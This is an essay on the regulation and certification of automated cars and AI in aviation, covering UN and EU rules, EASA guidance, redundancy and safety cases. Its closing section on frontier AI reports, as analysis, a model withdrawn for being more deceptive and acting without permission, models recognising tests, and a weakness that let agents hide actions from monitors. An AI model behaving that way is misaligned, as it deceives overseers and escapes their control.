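On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for two regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified those countries that the regulation would take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. Global Technical Regulation 26 covers much the same subjects but also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026) asked for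 public comments on the draft to help the American government decide its position.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | Takes effect in late January 2027 unless too many countries object |
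| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving, including in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Passed by vote; each country decides whether to adopt it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | AI in aviation, including systems that act without a person | Draft guidance |

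In July 2026, an amending law postponed the EU's original dates for Article 14, which were August 2026 and August 2027.

EASA's 2023 AI roadmap already included level 3 (advanced automation). Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft, extends the agency's technical guidance to that level. EASA describes the draft as the last concept paper in its current plan. It still called the draft "proposed" in September, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would be guidance; binding rules depend on NPA 2025-07 and the later proposal that EASA plans.

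The FAA does not appear to have published anything equivalent to level 3. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it favours gradual approvals, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems whose behaviour is fixed before service from those that keep learning. It also warns developers not to treat an AI system as if it could be responsible in the way a person is. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies' leaders will regularly review progress on flight-deck automation, which could eventually bring their positions closer.

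### A competent and careful driver

The UN regulations require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and not to create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. The comparison with a human driver is a sensible way to handle situations that nobody has listed, because a reviewer can ask what such a driver would have done in any of them. After the Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, for example, a careful driver would have stayed where they were and investigated.

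The comparison is less clear when caution matters as much as reaction time. Suppose a car is passing parked vans at 30 km/h when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 14.1 metres to stop, and hits the child at about 18 km/h. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard needs 8.3 metres. But a careful driver might already have slowed to 20 km/h beside the vans and would then stop in 8.1 metres. A manufacturer that models only a driver's reactions will set itself a lower standard than one that also models a driver's caution.

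Regulators seem likely to let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver. Under a proposed change to the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would be asked to explain its definition and how it allows for national differences. No method would be presumed better than another.

Manufacturers could also differ on whether to make the comparison overall or for each kind of situation. Suppose careful drivers would crash 100 times in normal conditions and twice in smoke, while an automated car would crash 20 times in normal conditions and ten times in smoke over the same distance. With 30 crashes against 102, the car is much safer overall, but it is five times as dangerous in smoke. A safety case that treated smoke separately would not support approval. One based on total crashes would, though the rule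 against unreasonable risk might still give a regulator grounds to object.

### What the safety case must contain

To show that a system meets the standard, a manufacturer needs a safety case and an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. The safety management system is the company's process for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the remedies work. Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and UN News (2026) adds that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria. A simulator that matched reality only in ordinary braking presumably could not support claims about emergencies.

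The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the regulations said they rely more on these elements, and on reporting from vehicles in service, than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). This approach is better for unforeseen situations than a fixed list of tests, which a manufacturer could prepare for one by one. But an auditor can only confirm that a company looks for unknown hazards in a disciplined way, and cannot identify the ones it missed.

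The approach also depends heavily on whoever reviews the safety case. At the group's January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether authorities must also meet the regulation's expertise requirements in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that only the authority that grants the approval must meet them. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a country could accept a car whose safety case its own experts have not examined. China said that its national regulation follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, which can make a country less dependent on each reviewer's judgement.

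### The EU's number for automated vehicles

The EU's older regulation is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In its original form, it gives manufacturers an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the measure leads to no unreasonable risk.

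The American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles an hour, so the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is roughly three times as strict. By the rule of three, demonstrating that figure directly would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 cars running day and night.

The figure covers all driving, so it is a weak limit on performance in emergencies. If an emergency arises once in 100,000 hours, then

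10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 10⁻⁵ emergencies per hour = 10⁻² deaths per emergency

A car could therefore kill someone in one of every 100 emergencies and still meet the limit, if it killed nobody the rest of the time.

The UN regulations have no such figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single "bright-line" measure of performance. The two differ less in practice, since the EU's number is optional and a manufacturer could put the same number in a UN safety case. A safety case can also set separate limits for smoke, floods or blackouts, which one overall number cannot, but whether it does depends on the manufacturer and the reviewer.

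### What EASA asks about the unforeseen

EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs. It aims to bound the remaining uncertainty, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the agency's 239-page draft. Developers declare the conditions in which the system will work and add protections for all other conditions. Every application goes through the same initial assessment of safety, security and ethics, and only the depth of the later work varies.

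A separate part of the framework deals with the risks of automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants in early discussions whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how it links to the safety assessment.

EASA starts from aviation's existing level of safety, which it says AI must not lower, although the draft would give some credit for a net safety benefit. It does not ask whether a system matches a competent pilot, which would be a very low standard in some emergencies. A machine could have matched the pilots who tried in a simulator to land a DC-10 damaged like United 232's, and still have crashed. But EASA's standard is no easier to apply to a single emergency, because it describes the safety of aviation as a whole.

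The draft covers only systems built for specific jobs. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task, as something regulators cannot currently certify. Large language models are within its scope, and the essay describes a cautious route for ready-made models, which limits how critical their functions may be. A developer could propose a system for many kinds of emergency, but would have to define its job and conditions precisely. A system meant to land the aircraft after the pilot collapses could meet that requirement much more easily than one meant to deal with whatever goes wrong.

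### Oversight when nobody is on board

EASA's level 3 systems have full authority to make and carry out decisions, so the draft introduces two forms of oversight for them. Remote oversight, in which a person elsewhere responds to the system's alerts, corresponds to level 3A. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person, which could allow an operation with no human involvement, as at level 3B. For example, a cargo drone might carry a separate computer that checks its height, position and battery, and triggers a landing if any of them goes outside its limits.

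With remote oversight, one event can produce more alerts than the staff can answer, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Evidence that one supervisor can handle one alert would not show that the supervisor could cope with a thunderstorm that triggered alerts from 50 drones in the same minute. An applicant would need to show what each drone does while it waits for a response.

Delegated oversight avoids the queue, but the designer must trade ease of verification against the range of problems the oversight system can detect. A simple system, like the drone's, is easy to verify but checks only what engineers thought to specify. A person watching a camera might also notice smoke, a crowd gathering at the landing site, or an aircraft flying strangely for no obvious reason. A system that could detect all of these would probably need learned components of its own, which would be as hard to certify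 as the ones it oversees and might make the same errors.

European drone rules allow flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, but require more evidence for them. The rules call these flights autonomous operations. EASA does not allow them in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. The operator needs either an authorisation based on a risk assessment or full certification.

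### Article 14 and its route into aviation

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many safety components and systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. It requires the developer to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
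- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

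The last ability on the list is hard to provide in an aircraft, which has no safe state to halt in until it lands. But Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly. The AI Act exempts aviation, road vehicles and ship equipment from most of its requirements because each already has its own safety law, and it amends those laws instead. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI in safety components. Article 109 makes the same change to the vehicle safety law under which the Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426.

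In aviation, EASA is largely responsible for turning those requirements into rules. It says its proposal, NPA 2025-07, is meant for the areas of aviation that Article 108 identifies and could later extend to others.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight fits the article fairly well. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", and an oversight computer is not one. EASA could reply that people design the oversight system, set its limits and remain responsible for it. It could also point out that Article 108 requires the Commission only to take Article 14 into account. That reading seems defensible, but neither EASA's consultation nor any court appears to have settled the question.

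### Intervention on the road and at sea

Road rules rely less on human intervention. UN Regulation 185 applies to systems that perform the whole driving task, including perception, decisions and control, so the system needs its own fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN group uses the term "mitigated risk condition" in its draft guidance for the state this fallback reaches, instead of the more common "minimal risk condition". Koopman objected that the common term implies a stopped car is as safe as possible, and the new term at least avoids that implication.

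EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows a manufacturer to include a remote operator in its safety concept. The operator may not drive the vehicle but can, for instance, approve a manoeuvre the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. Passengers must also have a way to ask the vehicle to stop. Someone who has not been watching the road could realistically use either power, because both require little knowledge of the situation. Neither would help if the vehicle were travelling at 100 km/h and had failed to detect an emergency.

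The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has insisted more on human control. In 2023, a working group preparing its code for autonomous ships agreed that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The organisation scheduled a voluntary version of the code for adoption in May 2026, with a mandatory version to take effect in 2032.

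This demand is easier to meet at sea, where two ships on collision courses may be visible to each other for many minutes. Meeting it still requires a working data link and a master who is not responsible for too many ships at once. To fight a fire on a ship with no crew, the master also needs remotely operated equipment.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Green's 2022 paper on government algorithms challenges the assumption behind Article 14 and similar laws. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight expected of them. They often fail to tell good machine recommendations from bad ones, and may override the good ones. He also objected that a nominal human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable while taking the blame for its mistakes, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

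The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, makes a similar complaint about assisted driving, in which a car steers itself but the driver remains responsible. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, it objects to UN rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its reasons are much the same as those Bainbridge gave in 1983.

Green's evidence comes mostly from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the official has time to think. Emergencies allow far less time, which strengthens his objection. But pilots train for their role much more than most officials do, and some interventions succeed, as the one by the Lion Air aircraft's previous crew did. His argument is a good reason to demand evidence about each oversight role, but it does not show that all of them fail.

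Article 14 is meant to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it and having organisations train them. This is unlikely to be enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

EASA's reply is better because it examines the role as well as the person. For EASA, a workable role includes alerting, training, override and recovery. If the role is unrealistic, the developer has to change the system or its level. However, EASA's published questions do not include a minimum success rate for human intervention. A developer could answer them with a plausible description of the supervisor's job, although trials with real supervisors and unannounced failures would be the most useful evidence.

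The UN road regulations partly avoid the objection by making the system responsible for the whole driving task, so that safety doesn't depend on a person rescuing the car. But this shifts the burden to the system's fallback and the safety case. Many robotaxi services also still use remote staff, whether or not the manufacturer relies on them in its safety argument.

Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that people can oversee it and submit its case for public review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a comparable role for organisations in air traffic control. Experienced controllers with technical training would continually test the AI's performance, compare findings across sectors to identify common errors, and decide when colleagues should use it. This work does not require anyone to react within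 seconds, so it avoids much of Green's objection. It could lead a centre to switch off a system that performs badly in thunderstorms before the next storm arrives, but it would not help a controller during an emergency nobody had anticipated.

### What happens after approval

Under all of these regimes, regulators expect to learn from systems in service. The UN regulations require manufacturers to continuously monitor how their vehicles perform and report the results, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later inspection. EASA asks how a developer will detect falling performance, cyber threats, misuse and data drift, a gradual change in conditions away from those in the training data. Under its draft, the initial risk assessment also continues after the system enters service.

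The AI Act's rules on monitoring products and reporting serious incidents are outside the part of the Act that Article 108 carries into aviation. Aviation relies instead on its existing reporting system, in which pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report certain events, generally within 72 hours.

That system depends on someone noticing the event. An aircraft with no crew has no pilot on board to report that it passed too close to another, and a machine that misreads a situation may also record it wrongly. The Cruise robotaxi's software registered a frontal collision as a side impact, so a search of its records for frontal collisions might have missed it. Regulators therefore need reports from outsiders as well. San Francisco's city staff and emergency dispatchers supplied much of the evidence about the cars that blocked streets during the blackout.

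Monitoring is good at finding large errors but slow to find small ones. Suppose a fleet operates for 10 million hours a year and meets one emergency every 100,000 hours, or 100 a year. The developer has claimed that the system fails in 1% of them.

| True failure rate | Expected failures per year | How soon monitoring would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10, where the developer predicted 1 | Probably within a year |
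| 2% | 2, where the developer predicted 1 | About nine years, for an 80% chance of detecting it |

The second row assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and no changes for nine years. Developers who retrain their networks every few months would never gather that much evidence about one version.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so reporting them would shorten the wait. How much it would help depends on which events must be reported. The UN group's draft guidance discusses thresholds for reporting, and a high threshold would leave out events that harm nobody. A robotaxi that waits 20 minutes at a dark traffic light may injure no one, but hundreds waiting at once can delay an ambulance.

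The EASA draft also allows evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything. Engineers can record what it would have done and compare this with what the crew did. The method is safe and uses real conditions, but if the system would have acted differently from the crew in an emergency, the recording cannot show what would have happened next.

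Regulators also need access to the data that companies collect. EASA recommends that authorities decide what documents, test evidence and audit access they need to oversee a system, and what needs independent assessment. The UN regulations require vehicles to keep safety-relevant data available for oversight. In countries that adopt them, a company should find it harder to withhold figures, as Waymo at first did after the blackout.

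## Whether aviation's model of certification carries over

Regulators have approved software whose failure could destroy an airliner without ever measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and such failures have been very rare. The argument for extending aviation's model is that a process with this record should also work for machines that decide. It rests on six premises:

- Engineers can specify the intended behaviour.
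- They can bound the operating conditions.
- Redundant parts fail independently.
- The certified design stays fixed.
- People report incidents, and investigators find the causes.
- The certifier is competent and independent.

Conventional equipment does not always satisfy them, as the 737 MAX showed. All six are harder to satisfy when a learned component makes the decisions, and some of the proposed remedies are much better than others.

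### Behaviour and conditions

Regulators gain confidence in conventional software by examining its requirements, design and code, but Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, points out that for a learned component they have only the training data to examine. Even high confidence leaves some risk, since an assessor who is 90% sure that each of ten aircraft types has fault-free software should expect one of the ten to have a fault.

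*Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) lists the input data, the network itself and its results as alternative things to examine. Rushby favours checking the results. He suggests that the industry turn the rules for safe flight already in flying handbooks into a precise logic for small, simple monitors. A monitor can check that the wheels are down before landing without being able to choose a runway.

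Such a rule works only if the monitor correctly detects what the aircraft is doing. In 2016, an Emirates Boeing 777 touched the runway in Dubai as its crew tried to abandon the landing. Touching down disabled the switch that would have raised the engine power, the crew retracted the wheels, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway. It can also be right to break a rule in an emergency, as when flight 1549 landed on a river with its wheels up. Engineers would have to write each exception in advance, so monitors are better at preventing known kinds of bad decisions than at permitting unusual good ones.

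Operating conditions are harder to bound for a system that acts than for one that advises, because its actions affect what it encounters next. A network that steers slightly left will see the runway from an angle that may be rare in its training data, and may then make a worse mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for networks that learn by copying an expert. If the network errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow with εT² instead of εT. With an error rate of one in 10,000 over 100 steps, the expected number of errors could be as high as one instead of 0.01.

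Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy the following year. Developers let the network act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers. This works well in a simulator for tasks that experts can do, but nobody could have supplied the answers for United 232.

### Two channels that make the same mistake

Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million, but only if their errors are unrelated. If p is each channel's failure probability and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

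Probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | How often both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.001 | Once in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | Once in 2,000 |

Here, with a correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, the second channel cuts failures about tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

Measured correlations between the failures of different program versions are often high. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 127 inputs.

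Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) that image-recognition networks tended to fail on the same images, whatever their architecture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a designer who wants two accurate channels that fail independently.

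None of these networks was flying an aircraft, and they made mistakes far more often than once in 1,000 demands, so the figures do not transfer directly. But they are good reason to make a developer prove that the two channels fail independently. To show that the second channel fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the first channel's failures, an assessor needs to observe about 3,000 failures of the first channel. If that channel fails once in 1,000 demands, this takes about 3 million demands. Testing the pair directly would take just as many.

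Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks and people made errors on the same cases only slightly more often than expected by chance. An attentive person may therefore be a better second channel than another network, if there is time to act.

Rushby describes a more promising remedy that he developed with Bev Littlewood. The second channel is a monitor simple enough that it may contain no faults. An assessor can multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is faulty. If the network fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident that the monitor is fault-free, the result is one failure in 100,000 demands. This avoids assuming that the channels fail independently, because a fault-free monitor works on hard inputs as well as easy ones. But the monitor covers only the dangers specified in its requirements, and Rushby leaves open whether the two channels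 can share sensors.

### A design that keeps changing

A type certificate covers a particular design, so developers usually freeze a network's weights before certification. In *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) object that recertifying each update can take years and cost millions of dollars, while some cars receive new software every couple of weeks. They want a quicker way to certify updates, partly because once developers fix a mistake, the software will not repeat it.

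Correcting a line of code usually affects only part of a program, but retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, so a newer version can be worse in ways that matter for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

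As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The manufacturer states what it may change, how it will test each change and what result each test must show. An aviation authority could let a developer add airports to a runway-recognition network without a full new approval. But the more versions are tested, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass. If each unsafe version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe versions passes is 64%. The plan would have to require fresh test data and a stricter threshold as the versions accumulate.

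### Investigators and certifiers

After an accident, investigators look for a cause that the manufacturer can correct across the fleet. With a learned component, they may reproduce the mistake from recorded inputs but be unable to explain why the network made it. EASA's draft calls for "development explainability", which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes as the technical detail that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Rushby's monitors would help more, because investigators could add a rule after each incident and every manufacturer's monitor could then enforce it, even if nobody understood the original network.

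Certifiers also have to understand the technology without depending on the company that sells it. The FAA learns mostly from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, for example, began with a white paper on the design, training data and test results of its cruise-altitude network, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Learning this way keeps the FAA's requirements practical, but it also makes the applicant one of the agency's main sources of information. EASA wrote general guidance first, which gives it a firmer starting point but less experience of what works.

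EASA advises authorities to form groups with expertise in safety, data, law and human factors, and to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants. These groups still have no agreed industry standard to check against. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for that standard, ED-324, which is later than the industry's previous target.

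### Three standards of acceptance

Even if all six premises held, regulators would still have to decide how safe the machine must be. For example, an emergency might occur once in 100,000 flight hours. The machine might fail catastrophically in one of every 1,000 such emergencies, and a competent pilot in one of every 100.

The machine's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten times the absolute limit for an airliner, but well within the 10⁻⁶ per hour that FAA guidance allows for catastrophic failures in the smallest aeroplanes. The airliner limit would exclude a machine ten times as reliable as the pilot, because safety analyses do not assign pilots a failure rate. But an absolute limit does not become more lenient when pilots perform poorly.

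A machine could be certified if it performed as well as a competent human, but regulators would have to choose which human to compare it with. Rivera and Dietrich note that pilots' abilities vary widely, and they describe an ASTM framework that would credit an imperfect system if it increases safety compared with the available human options. For Garmin Autoland, the available human is often a passenger. Even a machine that matched pilots' average safety would probably kill some people whom any ordinary pilot would have saved, and save others whom a pilot would have lost, because neural networks and people tend to fail on different inputs.

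EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) explains that certification had looked at what happens when equipment breaks and had generally given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Under the "net safety benefit" policy, EASA can lower the required assurance level by one, for example from B to C. This reduces the work the developer must do, but the severity classes and allowed failure probabilities stay the same.

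The 2021 policy covers only changes to single-engine aeroplanes and most small helicopters. The equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has already identified, and must not let the aircraft do anything new, such as fly on instruments. EASA will not accept level D for a catastrophic failure. The draft guidance on AI would extend the idea to learned components, again with a one-level limit, a minimum and an exclusion for the most catastrophic failures.

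DO-178C has 69 objectives at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D, so lowering software from B to C saves much less work than lowering it from C to D. EASA warns that the move from C to D could also let a developer use an easier method of showing compliance, and so get the same credit twice.

### Whether to credit lives saved

A hypothetical example shows the case for the credit. One type of accident kills 30 people a year in small aircraft, and a device would prevent half of those deaths in aircraft that carry it. At the lower assurance level, it is cheap enough for 60% of owners, so it saves nine people a year, while its own faults kill one. At the higher level, only 20% of owners buy it, so it saves three people a year and kills almost nobody. The lower level therefore saves a net five more people a year. Car regulators accept a similar trade-off for airbags, which have killed some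 people who would otherwise have lived.

But the comparison reverses if the cheaper device's faults kill more than six people a year, rather than one as estimated. Development assurance would find many of those faults, so the developer is asking to do less of the work that the estimate depends on. The benefit is also uncertain. EASA calls its own assessment qualitative and "somewhat subjective", and leaves the decision to an internal board.

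Like the relaxed standards for Garmin Autoland, the credit is easiest to defend when a device acts only if a crash is otherwise likely.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. Taken literally, this would rule out using Autoland when the only pilot is unconscious.

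### UL 4600 and the bias of safety cases

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, applies the method to autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It sets no pass mark for performance. The developer must support each claim with evidence and address long lists of hazards and common oversights. An independent assessor reviews the safety case.

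Developers must also attach measurements to the claims in their safety case and keep checking those claims in service. If they claim that a car detects pedestrians 50 metres away, every detection at a shorter distance is evidence against the claim, even if nobody gets hurt. This is an advantage for learned components, because developers can discover that part of the argument is wrong before an accident happens.

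Leveson, one of the leading critics of safety cases, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident supports her argument. It found that those preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

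Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby propose a related method in which developers record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. Learned components need such scrutiny more than most equipment, since a developer with a simulator can generate millions of favourable results by choosing easy scenarios. A regulator could require a separate team to choose the scenarios. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk.

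### Licensing a machine like a pilot

Regulators license pilots through a written examination, a flight test and supervised experience, and repeat the checks throughout a career. Since a deciding system does a pilot's job, an authority could license it in the same way instead of reviewing its requirements and source code. The licence could cover only easy conditions at first and be extended as the system gains experience.

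Flight experience alone proves little about a pilot's safety. An American airline captain needs at least 1,500 flight hours, but by the rule of three, that many hours without an accident rules out only accident rates above one in 500 hours. Examiners trust the candidate because they know how people generalise, which they do not know about a neural network. A person who calmly handles one engine failure will probably manage a slightly different one, and will not mistake a shadow for a wall because the brightness changed.

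The examination would also have to cover more than flying. Rushby lists radio work, interpreting weather, monitoring the other pilot and helping to organise an evacuation. In an emergency, a machine copilot might need to persuade a captain who is fixed on a wrong idea. In 1978, for example, an Air India 747 crashed off Mumbai after its captain trusted a faulty instrument. The machine would also have to recognise when the captain is right. Autopilots disconnect when flying becomes difficult, whereas human pilots hand over control explicitly. Rushby thinks a machine copilot must keep trying rather than simply disconnect.

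An examiner can give the same software a million tests, and its skills do not fade between checks as a human pilot's can. But a weakness in a licensed network would be present in every aircraft that used it, whereas a weak human pilot endangers one aircraft at a time. Examination is therefore a useful addition to the other evidence, especially for judgement and teamwork, but a poor replacement for it.

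### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Although EASA's draft treats artificial general intelligence as something that cannot yet be certified, AI developers are adopting terms from aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training on 29 September 2026, after a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" that would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review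 before it moves from research to internal use and then to release.

The most basic gap in a safety case for a general-purpose AI model is the lack of a stated use, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls a "given context". Engineers can list an aircraft's functions and rank the ways each could fail, but nobody can make an equivalent list for a model that may write software one minute and give medical advice the next. There is also no agreed failure limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that the risk is not unacceptable, which leaves the acceptable level undefined.

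A safety case for a training run also covers an unfinished model. Engineers test an aircraft's final design, but training changes the model and may give it abilities it lacked when the run began. Reviewers also can't assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Unlike an altimeter, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether it does.

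OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including containment and monitoring, so that one can fail without causing harm. As with redundant channels in an aircraft, this protection is weaker if the layers tend to fail together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Unlike a hydraulic leak, a capable model might deliberately look for such weaknesses in several layers at once.

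The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs, and they had no certificate to withhold. OpenAI's own advisory group may review its safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, but it would still have to establish its independence from its founders.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before developers show sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that the common benchmarks would include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help reviewers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they would need separate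 evidence of how often those safeguards fail.
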